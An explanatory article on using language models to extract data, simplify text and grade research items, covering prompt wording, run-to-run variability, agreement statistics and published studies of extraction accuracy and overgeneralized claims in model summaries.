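# Language models as extractors and graders in research: how prompt wording distorts comparisons, and what expert checking adds

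## What it means to measure with a language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by repeatedly computing how likely each possible next piece is and adding one. Researchers in medicine, the social sciences and the humanities now use such models to turn documents into data. A model can copy the sample size from each of a thousand trial reports, or label each report by whether the treatment worked, and researchers then analyze the results as they would a research assistant's coding. Used this way, the model is a measuring instrument and needs the same checks as any other.

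### Prompts and the three jobs

A prompt is the text that tells a model what to do. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) separates the system prompt from the user prompt. The system prompt holds the task description and the expected answer format, and the user prompt holds the item to work on. A team with many abstracts would normally write one system prompt and paste the abstracts one by one into the user prompt.

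Models work in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For each token *i* in its vocabulary the model computes a score *z*ᵢ from the text so far, and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(next token is *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Fang and colleagues compare next-token prediction to a logistic regression with thousands of predictors and a vocabulary of possible outcomes. If the prompt asks for one of two labels, such as "specific" or "vague", the most likely next token is one of those words, so the language model works as a classifier. The procedure doesn't guarantee that the most likely label is correct.

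Researchers use language models mainly to extract, rewrite and grade. A model used as an extractor copies or codes specified items from a text, such as technical terms or sample sizes. For rewriting, it produces a new version of a text, such as a plain-language summary of an abstract. As a grader, which many papers call an "LLM judge" or "autograder", it assigns a label or a score. These tasks differ in how easily a person can check the results. Anyone can compare an extracted sample size with the page it came from. A rewrite has no single right version, and a grade is right or wrong only relative to a codebook, which contains written definitions of each category and instructions for assigning it.

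### An invented study

The following study and its numbers are fictional, but it includes all three jobs. A team has 2,000 abstracts of treatment trials and a plain-language version of each, and wants to know whether simplification makes treatments sound more effective. The work has three steps, and each uses a prompt.

1. An extractor copies the treatment and the main outcome from each original abstract. Prompt 1 tells it what counts as a treatment and which outcome is the main one. The team puts the two terms into a fixed sentence, "[treatment] improves [outcome]", which becomes the claim to test.
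2. A second model writes the plain-language version. Prompt 2 sets the reading level, the length and what the new text must keep.
3. A grader receives the claim together with one text, either the original or the simplified version, and assigns an evidence direction: the text supports the claim, contradicts it, finds no effect or leaves the matter unsettled. Prompt 3 defines these four labels, and the team runs it 4,000 times.

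The study compares two conditions, the original abstracts and the simplified ones. Its result is the share of simplified abstracts labeled "supports" minus the share of originals labeled "supports". The study is only about the second step, simplification, but all three prompts can change the result. If Prompt 1 leads the extractor to pick a secondary outcome, the grader tests the wrong claim in both conditions. A request in Prompt 2 for a clear take-home message can lead the rewriting model to drop a hedge. If Prompt 3 counts any reported benefit as support, a simplified sentence that has lost its confidence interval may qualify more easily than the original sentence.

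### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Suppose that for one abstract the grader gives "supports" a probability of 0.7 and "unsettled" a probability of 0.3. The program normally draws the next token at random in these proportions, so ten runs of the same prompt yield about seven "supports" and three "unsettled". A setting called temperature changes the proportions by dividing every score by a number *T* before the formula above turns the scores into probabilities. At *T* = 1 the probabilities stay at 0.7 and 0.3, and at *T* = 0.5 they become about 0.84 and 0.16. As *T* approaches zero, the probability of "supports" approaches 1. In theory, then, a temperature of zero makes the output deterministic, though *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) adds "or should be".

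In practice the output still varies. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) describes how small rounding differences inside the model can grow until it produces a different token, which changes the rest of the answer. Horace He, writing in September 2025 in *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines, attributed most of the variation in rounding between runs to server load, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. A provider's servers process many users' requests in batches. The batch size depends on how busy the servers are, and it affects the order in which numbers are added and so the rounding.

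These disturbances affect some items more than others. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities across several processors and batch sizes and found that those close to 0 or 1 barely changed, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 changed substantially. This suggests that a grader's labels will stay the same for clear-cut abstracts but flip for borderline ones. Averages can hide such changes. When *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times on one task, the success rate stayed near 96%, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements.

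Several leading commercial models no longer let users set the temperature to zero, though much of the methodological advice still begins with that step. Fang and colleagues also recommend it, but warn that some randomness may remain. GPT-5 does not let users set a temperature. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that the interface rejects any non-default value from Claude Opus 4.7 onward, and that a temperature of zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells users of the company's current flagship to leave the setting out. These models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives an early difference between runs more opportunity to affect later text. A team that wants to know how stable its labels are has to run the prompt several times and count how often they change.

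Even if a hosted model gives perfectly repeatable results, its provider may update it without notice during a study, as Fang and colleagues point out. Providers also retire old versions. OpenAI lists a shutdown date of 1 April 2027 for the GPT-5.1 version dated 13 November 2025, less than seventeen months after that date. A model could easily be retired before a study that used it finishes peer review. Researchers can avoid the problem by downloading an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, and archiving it with their data.

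### Reliability and validity

An instrument's reliability is how consistently it gives the same answer when a measurement is repeated, and its validity is how well that answer captures what the researcher set out to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads four kilos too high is reliable, but its readings are wrong.

Repeating a measurement with a language model can mean several things. Repeat reliability is how consistently a model gives the same answer when the same prompt is run twice. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, adds inter-prompt reliability, which is how consistently a model gives the same answer when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. A later section covers the size of this wording effect. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends also testing agreement between different models. Doing well on one of these tests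 does not guarantee doing well on the others. In *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics* (2026), five models categorised lyrics in repeated rounds, and agreement between models was lower than each model's agreement with itself.

A language model's scores can be highly repeatable without being valid. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) examined 348 submissions to the European Commission's consultation on its AI Act from companies, authorities, NGOs and citizens, each with survey answers from the same respondent. A model scored every submission five times, from 0 to 5, for concern about safety, concern about rights and support for explainability. The five runs were nearly identical, with an intraclass correlation (an agreement measure for numerical scores, where 1 is perfect) above 0.99. But the scores' correlations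 with the respondents' own survey answers were only 0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explainability.

The prompt's wording partly explains the low correlations. The model was in essence asked "Does the text talk about safety risks?", while survey respondents were asked how worried they were. Nearly everyone who mentions safety in a consultation is worried about it, so the model's score could not distinguish mild from grave concern. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina do not treat the survey as the truth, since people also distort their survey answers. The low correlations therefore do not prove the model's scores wrong, but they do show that the scores cannot replace the survey, which no number of repeat runs would have revealed. The gap also differed between groups. Business associations appeared one standardised unit more concerned in their texts than in their survey answers, and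 public authorities 0.7 units less. Comparing the two groups on the model's scores alone would therefore give a different result from comparing them on the survey.

Statisticians draw the same distinction between random and systematic error. Random error scatters labels in no particular direction; it lowers reliability and tends to make real relationships look weaker. Systematic error pushes labels one way, and a larger sample does not remove it. Fang and colleagues describe a small case from education in which a model graded ten conversations, from 0 to 2, on how specific a student's study goal was. The model matched the expert score in three conversations and scored the other seven exactly one point too high. Its written rationale for one of the seven described the goal as "specific, measurable, and actionable", although the codebook covered specificity alone. Rerunning that prompt would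 mostly have reproduced the inflated scores.

The usual next step is therefore to compare the model's labels with human labels, normally from experts, which serve as the reference standard. Drawing on a review of 52 studies of second-language testing, Alghamdi and Alghizzi (2026) argue in *Conditional validity in LLM-mediated L2 assessment* that a good match is necessary but not sufficient, because a model can reproduce examiners' scores by tracking the length of an essay or the rarity of its words. *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* (2026) reports a similar problem with AMALIA, a Portuguese national model. The model's labels agreed closely with those of human annotators, but a clause-by-clause check showed that its process was far from the definition in the underlying theory. The study concludes that AMALIA is suitable for triage and first-pass labelling with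 human review, but not for drawing conclusions about the concept itself. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) points out that human coders, too, "can agree consistently on the wrong thing".

### Putting a number on agreement

Say that an expert in the invented study labels 200 of the original abstracts, and the team compares the grader's labels with hers. Few published trials contradict the claim under test, so "contradicts" is rare. Setting it against the other three labels together gives these counts:

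| | Expert: contradicts | Expert: other label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: contradicts | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Grader: other label | 8 | 188 | 196 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Accuracy is the share of all items on which the grader matches the reference standard, (2 + 188) / 200, or 95%. Precision is the share of the grader's "contradicts" labels that are correct, 2 of 4, or 50%. Recall is the share of true "contradicts" cases that the grader finds, 2 of 10, or 20%. The grader therefore misses eight of the 10 abstracts that contradict the claim, and a program that never assigned the "contradicts" label would have the same 95% accuracy.

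Chance-corrected measures exist to expose this. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement *p*ₑ that two raters would reach if each handed out labels at random but at their actual rates:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

In the table, the expert uses "contradicts" 5% of the time and the grader 2%. By chance, both would choose it in 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1% of cases, and both would choose another label in 0.95 × 0.98 = 93.1%. Chance agreement, *p*ₑ, is therefore 0.932, and kappa is κ = (0.95 − 0.932) / (1 − 0.932), or about 0.26. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level, and the one-line program gets exactly 0. Suppose instead that half of the abstracts had contradicted the claim and the grader had also made ten errors, five in each direction. Accuracy would still be 95%, but chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would be 0.90.

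Krippendorff's alpha instead uses disagreement: α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, allows missing labels, and can treat small disagreements on an ordered scale as less serious than large ones. Here the observed disagreement is 5%, and two labels drawn at random from the pooled 400 would differ 6.8% of the time, so alpha is again about 0.26. Fang and colleagues obtained an alpha of 0.22 for the ten student conversations, and 0.89 after revising the prompt several times. They also warn that measuring agreement on the items used to tune the prompt overstates it, and they advise holding back some labelled items for a final test.

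Neither coefficient has a natural pass mark. The familiar bands, in which 0.21 to 0.40 counts as "fair" and anything above 0.80 as "almost perfect", come from the personal opinion of two statisticians in 1977. Critics object that kappa is too harsh on rare labels because it takes the base rates as given, so it is safer to report it with precision and recall for each label. Fang and colleagues recommend setting the required level of agreement in advance, according to what the study needs, and not expecting a model to match experts much better than experts match each other.

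The sample matters as much as the formula, because with only ten true cases, two more hits would have doubled the recall. A team can have the expert label extra abstracts of the rare kind, but precision and kappa then describe the enriched sample, not the full 2,000. Expert labels can also help correct the grader's totals, as a later section explains. This table covers only the originals in the invented study. The grader may err more often, or in another direction, on the simplified versions, so the expert also has to label a sample of those for the comparison.

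## Extracting terms and data from papers

In the hypothetical study of simplified abstracts, the extractor runs first, and its output is the easiest of the three to check. But published accuracy figures for extraction range from below 50% to 100%. GPT-5.2 scored 46.5% in one test and 88.7% in another. Much of that gap comes from differences in what the researchers asked for and how they scored the answers.

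### From PDF to data table

In *Automating data extraction in meta-research*, Simsa, Buts and colleagues (2026) had five models extract 18 variables from each of 43 psychology papers. Meta-research studies how researchers work, so the variables included the sample size, the software and whether the team had shared its data. Blanchard and colleagues had already coded the same papers by hand, and their dataset was the reference standard. A script sent each paper to each model with one long prompt covering all 18 variables.

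Simsa and colleagues submitted the original PDFs, but other teams extract the text first and can lose part of it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI*, Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues (2026) converted every paper to plain text, so the models received no figures or table layouts. In *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*, Simmons, Evans and colleagues (2025) at the UK Health Security Agency split papers into chunks and gave the model only those that best matched each question. If that search misses the right chunk, the model never receives the answer.

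Each variable then needs a definition. Blanchard's coders had answered the question "What device was used to collect data?" Some papers also reported brain scans or one-off questionnaires, so the prompt limited the question to data used in the network analysis, the statistical method all 43 papers shared. It also listed seven permitted answers, from smartphone to pen and paper.

The prompt also sets the output format. Simsa and colleagues asked for JSON, a text format in which each value follows the name of its field, so that a script could merge the replies into one table. They required yes-or-no variables to be coded as 1 or 0.

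The model had to write "check" when the paper did not support a confident answer, and in a real project a person would then look the item up. Simsa and colleagues consider this option crucial because, in their experience, models without it tend to make up a value when the paper gives none. The model also had to copy out the passage behind each value, so a reviewer can search the PDF for it instead of reading the whole paper. A quotation that isn't in the paper is a warning sign, although a genuine quotation can still come from the wrong part of the study.

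Finally, a person compared each value with the reference standard and marked it correct, incorrect or "check". Values only had to match in meaning, so "twice daily" matched "2". One extra or missing item in a list, such as a software package, made the whole answer incorrect.

### Four kinds of error

Suppose a trial randomised 212 patients, 198 of them finished, and the prompt asks for the number randomised. Answering "not reported" when a table gives the 212 is an omission. A wrong value is a miscopied number, such as 221. Returning 198 is a wrong item, because the number is in the paper but counts the patients who finished. A fabrication has no basis in the paper, such as a mean age of 54 when the paper gives no ages. The wrong item is probably the hardest to catch, since the number and the supporting quotation are both genuine.

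The most common kind of error varies among the studies that count errors. In two of them, it was omission. Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, used ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to extract data from 36 studies behind a Japanese sepsis guideline. They classed both wrong values and wrong items as "incorrect". Missing and incorrect data together made up 91% of all errors. For clinical outcomes under the standard prompt, missing data alone accounted for 73% to 93% of each model's errors, and fabrications for 4% to 10%.

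The pattern was similar when GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 extracted data from 58 trial reports used in six published meta-analyses. Missing fields made up 88% of the errors and wrong values 10%. Precision was high, so most of what the models extracted was right, but recall for statistical results ranged from 0.21 to 0.76 depending on the model and the prompt. Prompts customised to the medical topic, which named the outcomes to look for, such as hip bone mineral density, helped most. They raised recall by about 15 percentage points on average and lowered precision by less than one point.

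Asking for more does not always work so well. Murton, Boulton and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Large‐Language Models for Efficient Data Extraction in Systematic Reviews*, developed prompts for GPT-4o on lung cancer trials and tested most of them on trials in two other diseases. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

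F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. The model's F1 was 0.86 to 0.95 for the trials' design and patient characteristics, and 0.78 to 0.85 for the main efficacy result. When the prompts asked for every time point, analysis and subgroup, it fell to 0.22 for one disease and 0.30 for the other, compared with 1.0 and 0.92 for human extractors. With an early prompt, the model missed most of the subgroup data. When follow-up prompts told it to find all possible subgroups, it found more of them but also returned subgroups and time points that were not in the papers. On this evidence, naming the outcomes that matter is a fairly safe way to reduce omissions, but asking for everything a paper might contain replaces some omissions with fabrications.

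Other studies found more wrong answers than omissions. For Sulaimanov and colleagues, the most common error was misclassification, meaning any answer that neither matched the reference standard nor wrongly said "not reported". Simmons and colleagues used Llama 3-70B, an open-weight model from 2024, to extract 173 fields from 24 public health studies. Major errors affected 21% of the fields, missing data 4.6% and fabrication 1.2%. Their prompts were short open questions, such as "What were the outcomes this study monitored?", whereas the human reviewers had recorded only the outcomes that mattered to their own review. Only one of the 24 answers about outcomes was fully accurate. A model can find some answer to an open question in almost any paper, which may be why it gave wrong items instead of omitting data. Studies also categorize errors differently. Simmons and colleagues counted an outcome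 that the paper never evaluated as a major error, but another team might have called it a fabrication.

### Forty-three papers and five models

The five models that Simsa and colleagues tested were current in early 2026, though Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger ones since.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | "Check" | Cost for all 43 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 91.3% | 7.3% | 1.4% | $10.70 |
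| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 90.6% | 8.7% | 0.6% | $2.18 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 88.9% | 10.1% | 1.0% | $6.66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.7% | 8.8% | 2.5% | $2.41 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.6% | 9.3% | 11.0% | $0.71 |

GPT-5 mini comes last because it answered "check" so often, but it gave wrong answers slightly less often than Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Without the "check" answers, the five models score between 89.5% and 92.6%. A team with time to look up one value in nine might reasonably prefer the cheapest model.

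Accuracy differed more between variables than between models. Across all five models, the title was correct every time, the sample size in 98.1% of cases and the number of measurements per day in 97.2%. Papers usually state these details outright. The lowest scores included those for the country of data collection and the software packages used to estimate the network (72.6% each), whether the authors had declared their analysis code public (75.4%), and the collection device (75.5%). Simsa and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to inference, since these variables often require a reader to combine or interpret statements.

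Inference is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The extracted names of the packages used to draw the networks were correct in 96.7% of cases, and these are software names just like the estimation packages. All-or-nothing marking of lists penalises any variable with several parts, and Simsa and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of each definition may also have mattered.

The "check" flag also protected against some kinds of error better than others. For code sharing, the models used it in 16.6% of cases and were wrong in 8.1%. For the estimation packages, they never used it and 27.4% of the answers were wrong, so a reviewer who looked only at flagged items would have missed all of those errors.

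The models also gave each answer a confidence score from 0 to 1. Claude 4.6 Opus's average score, 0.92, was close to its accuracy, 93%, but a reviewer needs wrong answers to have lower scores than right ones. The usual measure of this is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. It was 0.77 for Claude 4.6 Opus and 0.56 for GPT-5 mini. Reviewers can use scores like these to help decide what to check first, but not to determine which answers are safe to leave unchecked.

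The reference standard also contained errors. Simsa and colleagues went back to the papers for the 65 entries on which most models had been marked wrong, and corrected the human coding in 20 of them. This check was sensible, but it missed any human errors that most models had agreed with. Correcting 20 of the 774 entries can have raised a model's score by at most about 2.6 percentage points.

Each model read each paper once, and extraction can vary a good deal between runs, so small differences in the ranking mean little. Oami and colleagues repeated their extraction in three sessions over several weeks, and only 45% to 66% of the outputs for outcome data were consistent. They used the public chat websites, where they did not control the model version or its settings. Simmons and colleagues controlled both and set the temperature to 0.01, yet on average only seven of ten consecutive runs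 returned the same answer.

### Different instructions for models and coders

Preregistering a study means publishing its hypotheses and methods before collecting or analysing the data. Blanchard's questionnaire gave the human coders one line, "75. Preregistration?" The models' prompt ran to about a hundred words. It explained what counts as registration, named two websites that host registrations, described where in a paper to look for a link, and warned against confusing preregistration with the general registration of a clinical trial.

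Simsa and colleagues added this kind of detail after models made mistakes in a pilot. The pilot used five of the 43 papers, which slightly inflates the final score because the prompt was tested partly on papers used to tune it, a problem Fang and colleagues describe.

The models' answers on preregistration matched the reference standard in 83.7% of cases, but the models had a detailed definition and the people who coded the reference standard had almost none. If a paper mentions only an entry in a clinical trial registry, a coder who reads "Preregistration?" might well enter yes, while a model that follows its prompt answers no. The model's answer is then marked as an error, although both followed their instructions. The recheck of disputed entries would catch some of these cases, but only where most of the models had disagreed with the coder.

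The mismatch can also favour the model. If a model given the long definition were more accurate than the coders, the definition might be the reason, and coders given the same hundred words might do just as well. Simsa and colleagues cite an earlier review's median error rate of about 25% for human data extraction. That rate comes from different papers and variables, so it does not show that the models were more accurate than Blanchard's coders.

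The coders could open supplementary files and follow citations, while the models had only the paper, so Simsa and colleagues describe the models' accuracy figures as lower bounds. However, the models had the advantage of fuller instructions, and the study cannot separate the two effects. A fair comparison would give models and people the same codebook and documents, and would have someone else determine the correct answers.

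### Why the scores differ so much

Two further studies show how much a score can depend on the source material and how answers are marked. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*, gave both models eight papers on repeat knee ligament surgery in children and adolescents, with 48 fields to fill in per paper. Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* (health economics and outcomes research), used a commercial review platform to extract data on the costs and care of patients with advanced pancreatic cancer.

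| Study | Material | What counted as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simsa and colleagues | 18 variables, 43 psychology papers | Same meaning, as judged by a person; lists complete | 79.6% to 91.3% |
| Vivekanantha and colleagues | 48 fields, 8 surgery papers | Same meaning, as judged by a person; all details present | about 85% for each model |
| Wang-Silvanto and colleagues | Costs, care and patient data in cancer papers | Agreement with another team's table, as judged by a person | 72.9% on average |
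| Sulaimanov and colleagues | 22 variables, 91 brain-imaging papers | Exact match after automatic tidying | 46.5% to 56.4% |

The marking rule alone can change a model's score by several percentage points. For an answer to be fully correct, Vivekanantha and colleagues required every measure of spread along with an average, and a percentage along with every count. An answer that gave the mean but left out the range was "partially correct". Under that rule, GPT-5.2 was fully correct in 328 of 384 fields, or 85%. If partially correct answers also counted, its score would be 93%.

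Exact matching is even stricter. All four models tested by Sulaimanov and colleagues scored 0% on the variable for a paper's main performance result because their answers were formatted differently from the reference standard. That was one of 22 variables, so it could lower the total score by no more than 4.5 points. Format probably lowered scores on other variables too, since the models matched the journal's name in only about a third of the papers, and that name is easy to find.

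The questions were also harder. On simple categories, such as the year or the type of AI, the four models scored 89% to 93%, much like the models in the psychology study. On variables that required judgement across several sections, such as whether a paper followed reporting guidelines, they scored 3% to 16%. Sample size was in this difficult group. GPT-5.2 matched the reference in 4% of the papers and Gemini 3 Pro in 57%, compared with 98% across the models in the psychology study. A brain-imaging paper can contain several numbers that look like a sample size, and Sulaimanov and colleagues think the models differed in how well they identified the main group of patients. The studies also used different model settings. Sulaimanov and colleagues left the reasoning modes off, whereas Vivekanantha and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 with reasoning set to high.

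In the pancreatic cancer study, accuracy ranged from 58% to 88% across papers. On average, 13.4% of the values were incorrect, about as many as were missing (7.9%) and incomplete (5.3%) combined. The reviewers found no fabrications. Incorrect values were most common for costs, at 25%, which Wang-Silvanto and colleagues attribute to inconsistent reporting in the papers. The drug company Astellas sponsored the study, which covered one platform and one subject.

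A perfect score may only mean that the extraction task was easy. Ishikane and colleagues reported 100% extraction accuracy for a tool built on OpenAI's o3. Challener and O’Horo (2026) objected in *Comment on “Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System”* that the tool read only the first 10,000 characters of each paper. It filled seven fields, such as theme, time and place. A reader could complete all of them from the abstract, and none explicitly required a number.

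Vivekanantha and colleagues ran two models, hoping each would make up for the other's mistakes. They report in their abstract that at least one model was fully correct in 95.1% of fields, but the counts in their results add up to 339 of 384, or 88.3%. Even the lower figure is higher than the accuracy a reviewer could obtain, because the reviewer doesn't know in advance which model is right. The reviewer can compare the outputs to find disagreements, and the two models received different marks in 26 fields. In 43 others both were wrong or both were incomplete, and if they gave the same faulty answer, comparing their outputs would not reveal the error. Someone still has to check a sample of the answers on which the models agree, or verify every value against the paper, as in the human-verified extraction that Gartlehner and colleagues tested.

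### Finding the difficult terms

Identifying words that are too technical for the public takes more judgment than extracting a sample size, because the answer depends partly on the reader and nothing in the text marks such words. Xia, Unde and colleagues (2025), in *JEBS*, built a dataset for this task from 400 biomedical abstracts and their human-written plain-language versions. Two annotators compared the texts, marked the expert terms in the originals and linked each to whatever had replaced it. The dataset contains 10,314 terms, or about 26 per abstract.

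Scoring one annotator's list of marked terms against the other's gave an F1 of 0.52. If both had marked the same number of terms, each would have found only about half of the other's.

Some of the disagreement is about where a term begins and ends. The dataset includes the sentence "Ring sutures induced cataract more frequently than other procedures." The reference standard lists "Ring sutures" and "cataract". Llama 3 returned "sutures" and "cataract", and DeBERTa, a smaller and older language model, returned "Ring" and "cataract". "Ring" alone looks like a mistake, but "sutures" is defensible because some readers need to be told that sutures are stitches. Readers who already know that may still wonder what a ring suture is.

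A public competition in 2024, the PLABA track of the Text Retrieval Conference, used the same dataset for its Task 2. Task 1 was to rewrite whole abstracts. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (Ondov, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes how Task 2 worked. In Task 2A, a system received an abstract and had to list the words and phrases that a consumer would not understand. In later parts of Task 2, it had to choose how to handle each term, such as with a synonym or an explanation, and write the new wording.

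Ondov and colleagues traced many of the annotators' disagreements to small differences in where a term starts or ends, so they accepted any answer that overlapped at least 75% with a reference term. Under this rule, a long phrase with one stray word can still match, but "sutures" does not match "Ring sutures" because it covers only half the words. The rule also does not settle whether a word is difficult enough to mark. Ondov and colleagues note that even "indicate" may count as a term to simplify, with "show" as its replacement. One annotator might mark it and another might not, and both would be following the instructions.

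Scores in Task 2A were low, with F1 between 0.05 and 0.50 for the nine entries from competing teams. The organisers' own systems scored 0.25 for a program based on a medical dictionary, 0.41 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 0.53 for DeBERTa. DeBERTa's score isn't comparable to the annotators' 0.52, and so isn't evidence of human-level performance, because the competition scored systems against every term that either annotator had marked. Against each annotator separately, DeBERTa averaged 0.43. Against only the terms that both had marked, it scored 0.30 and Llama 3 scored 0.31, so the choice of annotations also changes which model ranks higher.

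The comparison was also uneven. DeBERTa had trained on a quarter of the annotated data and could learn the annotators' habits. Llama 3 received one sentence at a time, with a short instruction to list "non-consumer biomedical terms" and no definition or examples. Medical knowledge did not seem to help a model judge whether the public would know a term. BioBERT, which was trained on biomedical text, scored 0.39, and the general-purpose BERT scored 0.43.

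Models much stronger than the 2024 Llama 3 have since appeared, and they would probably follow a detailed codebook far better. But no model can agree fully with two annotators who disagree with each other. The codebook would have to specify who the reader is and how much of a phrase to mark. Without these rules, a study that counts how many difficult terms survive simplification can reach opposite conclusions about the same sentence. For example, if the plain version says "ring stitches", the difficult term counts as removed if the extractor marked "sutures", but as kept if it marked "Ring".

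## Simplifying and summarising scientific text

A plain-language version of a scientific text has to replace difficult terms and still make the same claim as the original. Simplification changes the wording and keeps the content, while summarising also involves choosing what to leave out. Research teams have a good reason to use a language model for both tasks. Medical writers spend an average of more than 165 minutes on one plain-language summary, and a language model can cut drafting time by over 40%, according to research that *ReLay* (2026) cites.

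### What the plain version must keep

A trial result includes who took part, how large and how uncertain the effect was, and what the researchers compared the treatment with. Tense matters too, because changing the past tense to the present makes a finding from one study sound like a general fact. The invented result below loses these details one by one.

| Step | Sentence | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Among adults over 65 with knee arthritis, pain after 12 weeks was 0.8 points lower on a 10-point scale with the drug than with placebo (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.5). | |
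| 1 | Among adults over 65 with knee arthritis, pain after 12 weeks was 0.8 points lower on a 10-point scale with the drug than with placebo. | Uncertainty |
| 2 | Among adults over 65 with knee arthritis, pain after 12 weeks was lower with the drug than with placebo. | Size of effect |
| 3 | Among adults over 65 with knee arthritis, pain was lower after 12 weeks on the drug. | Comparison |
| 4 | Pain was lower after taking the drug. | Population and duration |
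| 5 | The drug reduces pain. | Past tense |

After the first two steps, the sentence is still true of the trial. From step 3 on, a reader will probably take "lower" to mean lower than before treatment. That comparison isn't in the original, and people on placebo often improve too. One more change would turn the claim into advice, such as "People with arthritis should consider the drug."

Plain language doesn't require any of these losses. A careful writer could put: "In a study of people over 65 with knee arthritis, those who took the drug for 12 weeks had slightly less pain than those who took a dummy pill. The real difference could be almost nothing." This takes a second sentence, and models seem less likely than people to add the extra words. *An Architectural Advantage of the Instruction-Tuned LLM in Containing the Readability-Accuracy Tension* (Githinji, Melliou and colleagues, 2025)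 compared human simplifications of biomedical abstracts with versions by two open-weight models, Mistral-Small 3 and Qwen2.5. The human versions were on average 9% longer than the originals, while the models' versions were 15% to 17% shorter.

### Broadened claims in 4,900 summaries

The largest study of this problem is Peters and Chin-Yee's *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025). They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Llama and DeepSeek. The oldest model dated from 2023, and they tested the newest in March 2025. Of the summaries, 4,300 were of abstracts and 600 were of full medical articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from four leading medical journals and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science*.

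They looked for three kinds of broad claim. A generic describes a whole category without a number or a word like "some", as in "parental warmth is protective". A present-tense claim extends a result beyond the sample studied. For example, one abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats, but ChatGPT wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. An action-guiding claim recommends something. One abstract described its results as supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered".

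Two experts in corpus analysis and science communication labelled each text "generalized" if its results contained at least one generalized claim, and "restricted" otherwise. A third researcher, who did not know where each text came from, coded 100 of the texts by the same criteria. Agreement was high (kappa 0.79 to 0.95), so the codebook seems to work well. Peters and Chin-Yee describe only the third coder as blinded, so the first two may have known which texts a model had written.

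All the models except GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models, six of the ten, were significantly more likely than the original abstracts to make a broad claim. Newer models tended to do worse. In the medical abstracts, Llama 2 added broad claims in a net 31% of cases and Llama 3.3 in 69%. ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception, at 21% compared with 30% for the older GPT-4 Turbo.

For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarise new research for clinicians. The expert summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they made broad claims. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek made broad claims more often than the expert summaries did (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the odds ratio divides one group's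 odds by the other's. This ratio is easy to misread as "five times as often". If 40% of expert summaries had contained a broad claim, for example, their odds would be 0.67. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 3.23, or a probability of 76%, which is much higher than 40% but less than double.

### The prompt that asked for accuracy

Peters and Chin-Yee tried three prompts on the abstracts. One asked only for a summary. Another told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, a phrase that had improved accuracy in earlier research. The third told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table gives the net increase in texts with a broad claim, compared with the originals.

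| Model | Abstracts | Plain request | Step by step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 200, mixed | 7% | 5% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 200, mixed | 16.5% | 12.5% | 21.5% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 100, medical | 45% | 55% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100, medical | 69% | 56% | 73% |
| DeepSeek | 100, medical | 26% | 48% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100, medical | 11% | 19% | 4% |

Five of the six models made more broad claims when asked for accuracy. Overall, the odds of broad claims were 1.9 times as high as with the plain request (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The *p*-value was 0.020, just under the study's threshold of 0.025, so the evidence for an average effect is not overwhelming, but DeepSeek's increase is much too large to dismiss as noise.

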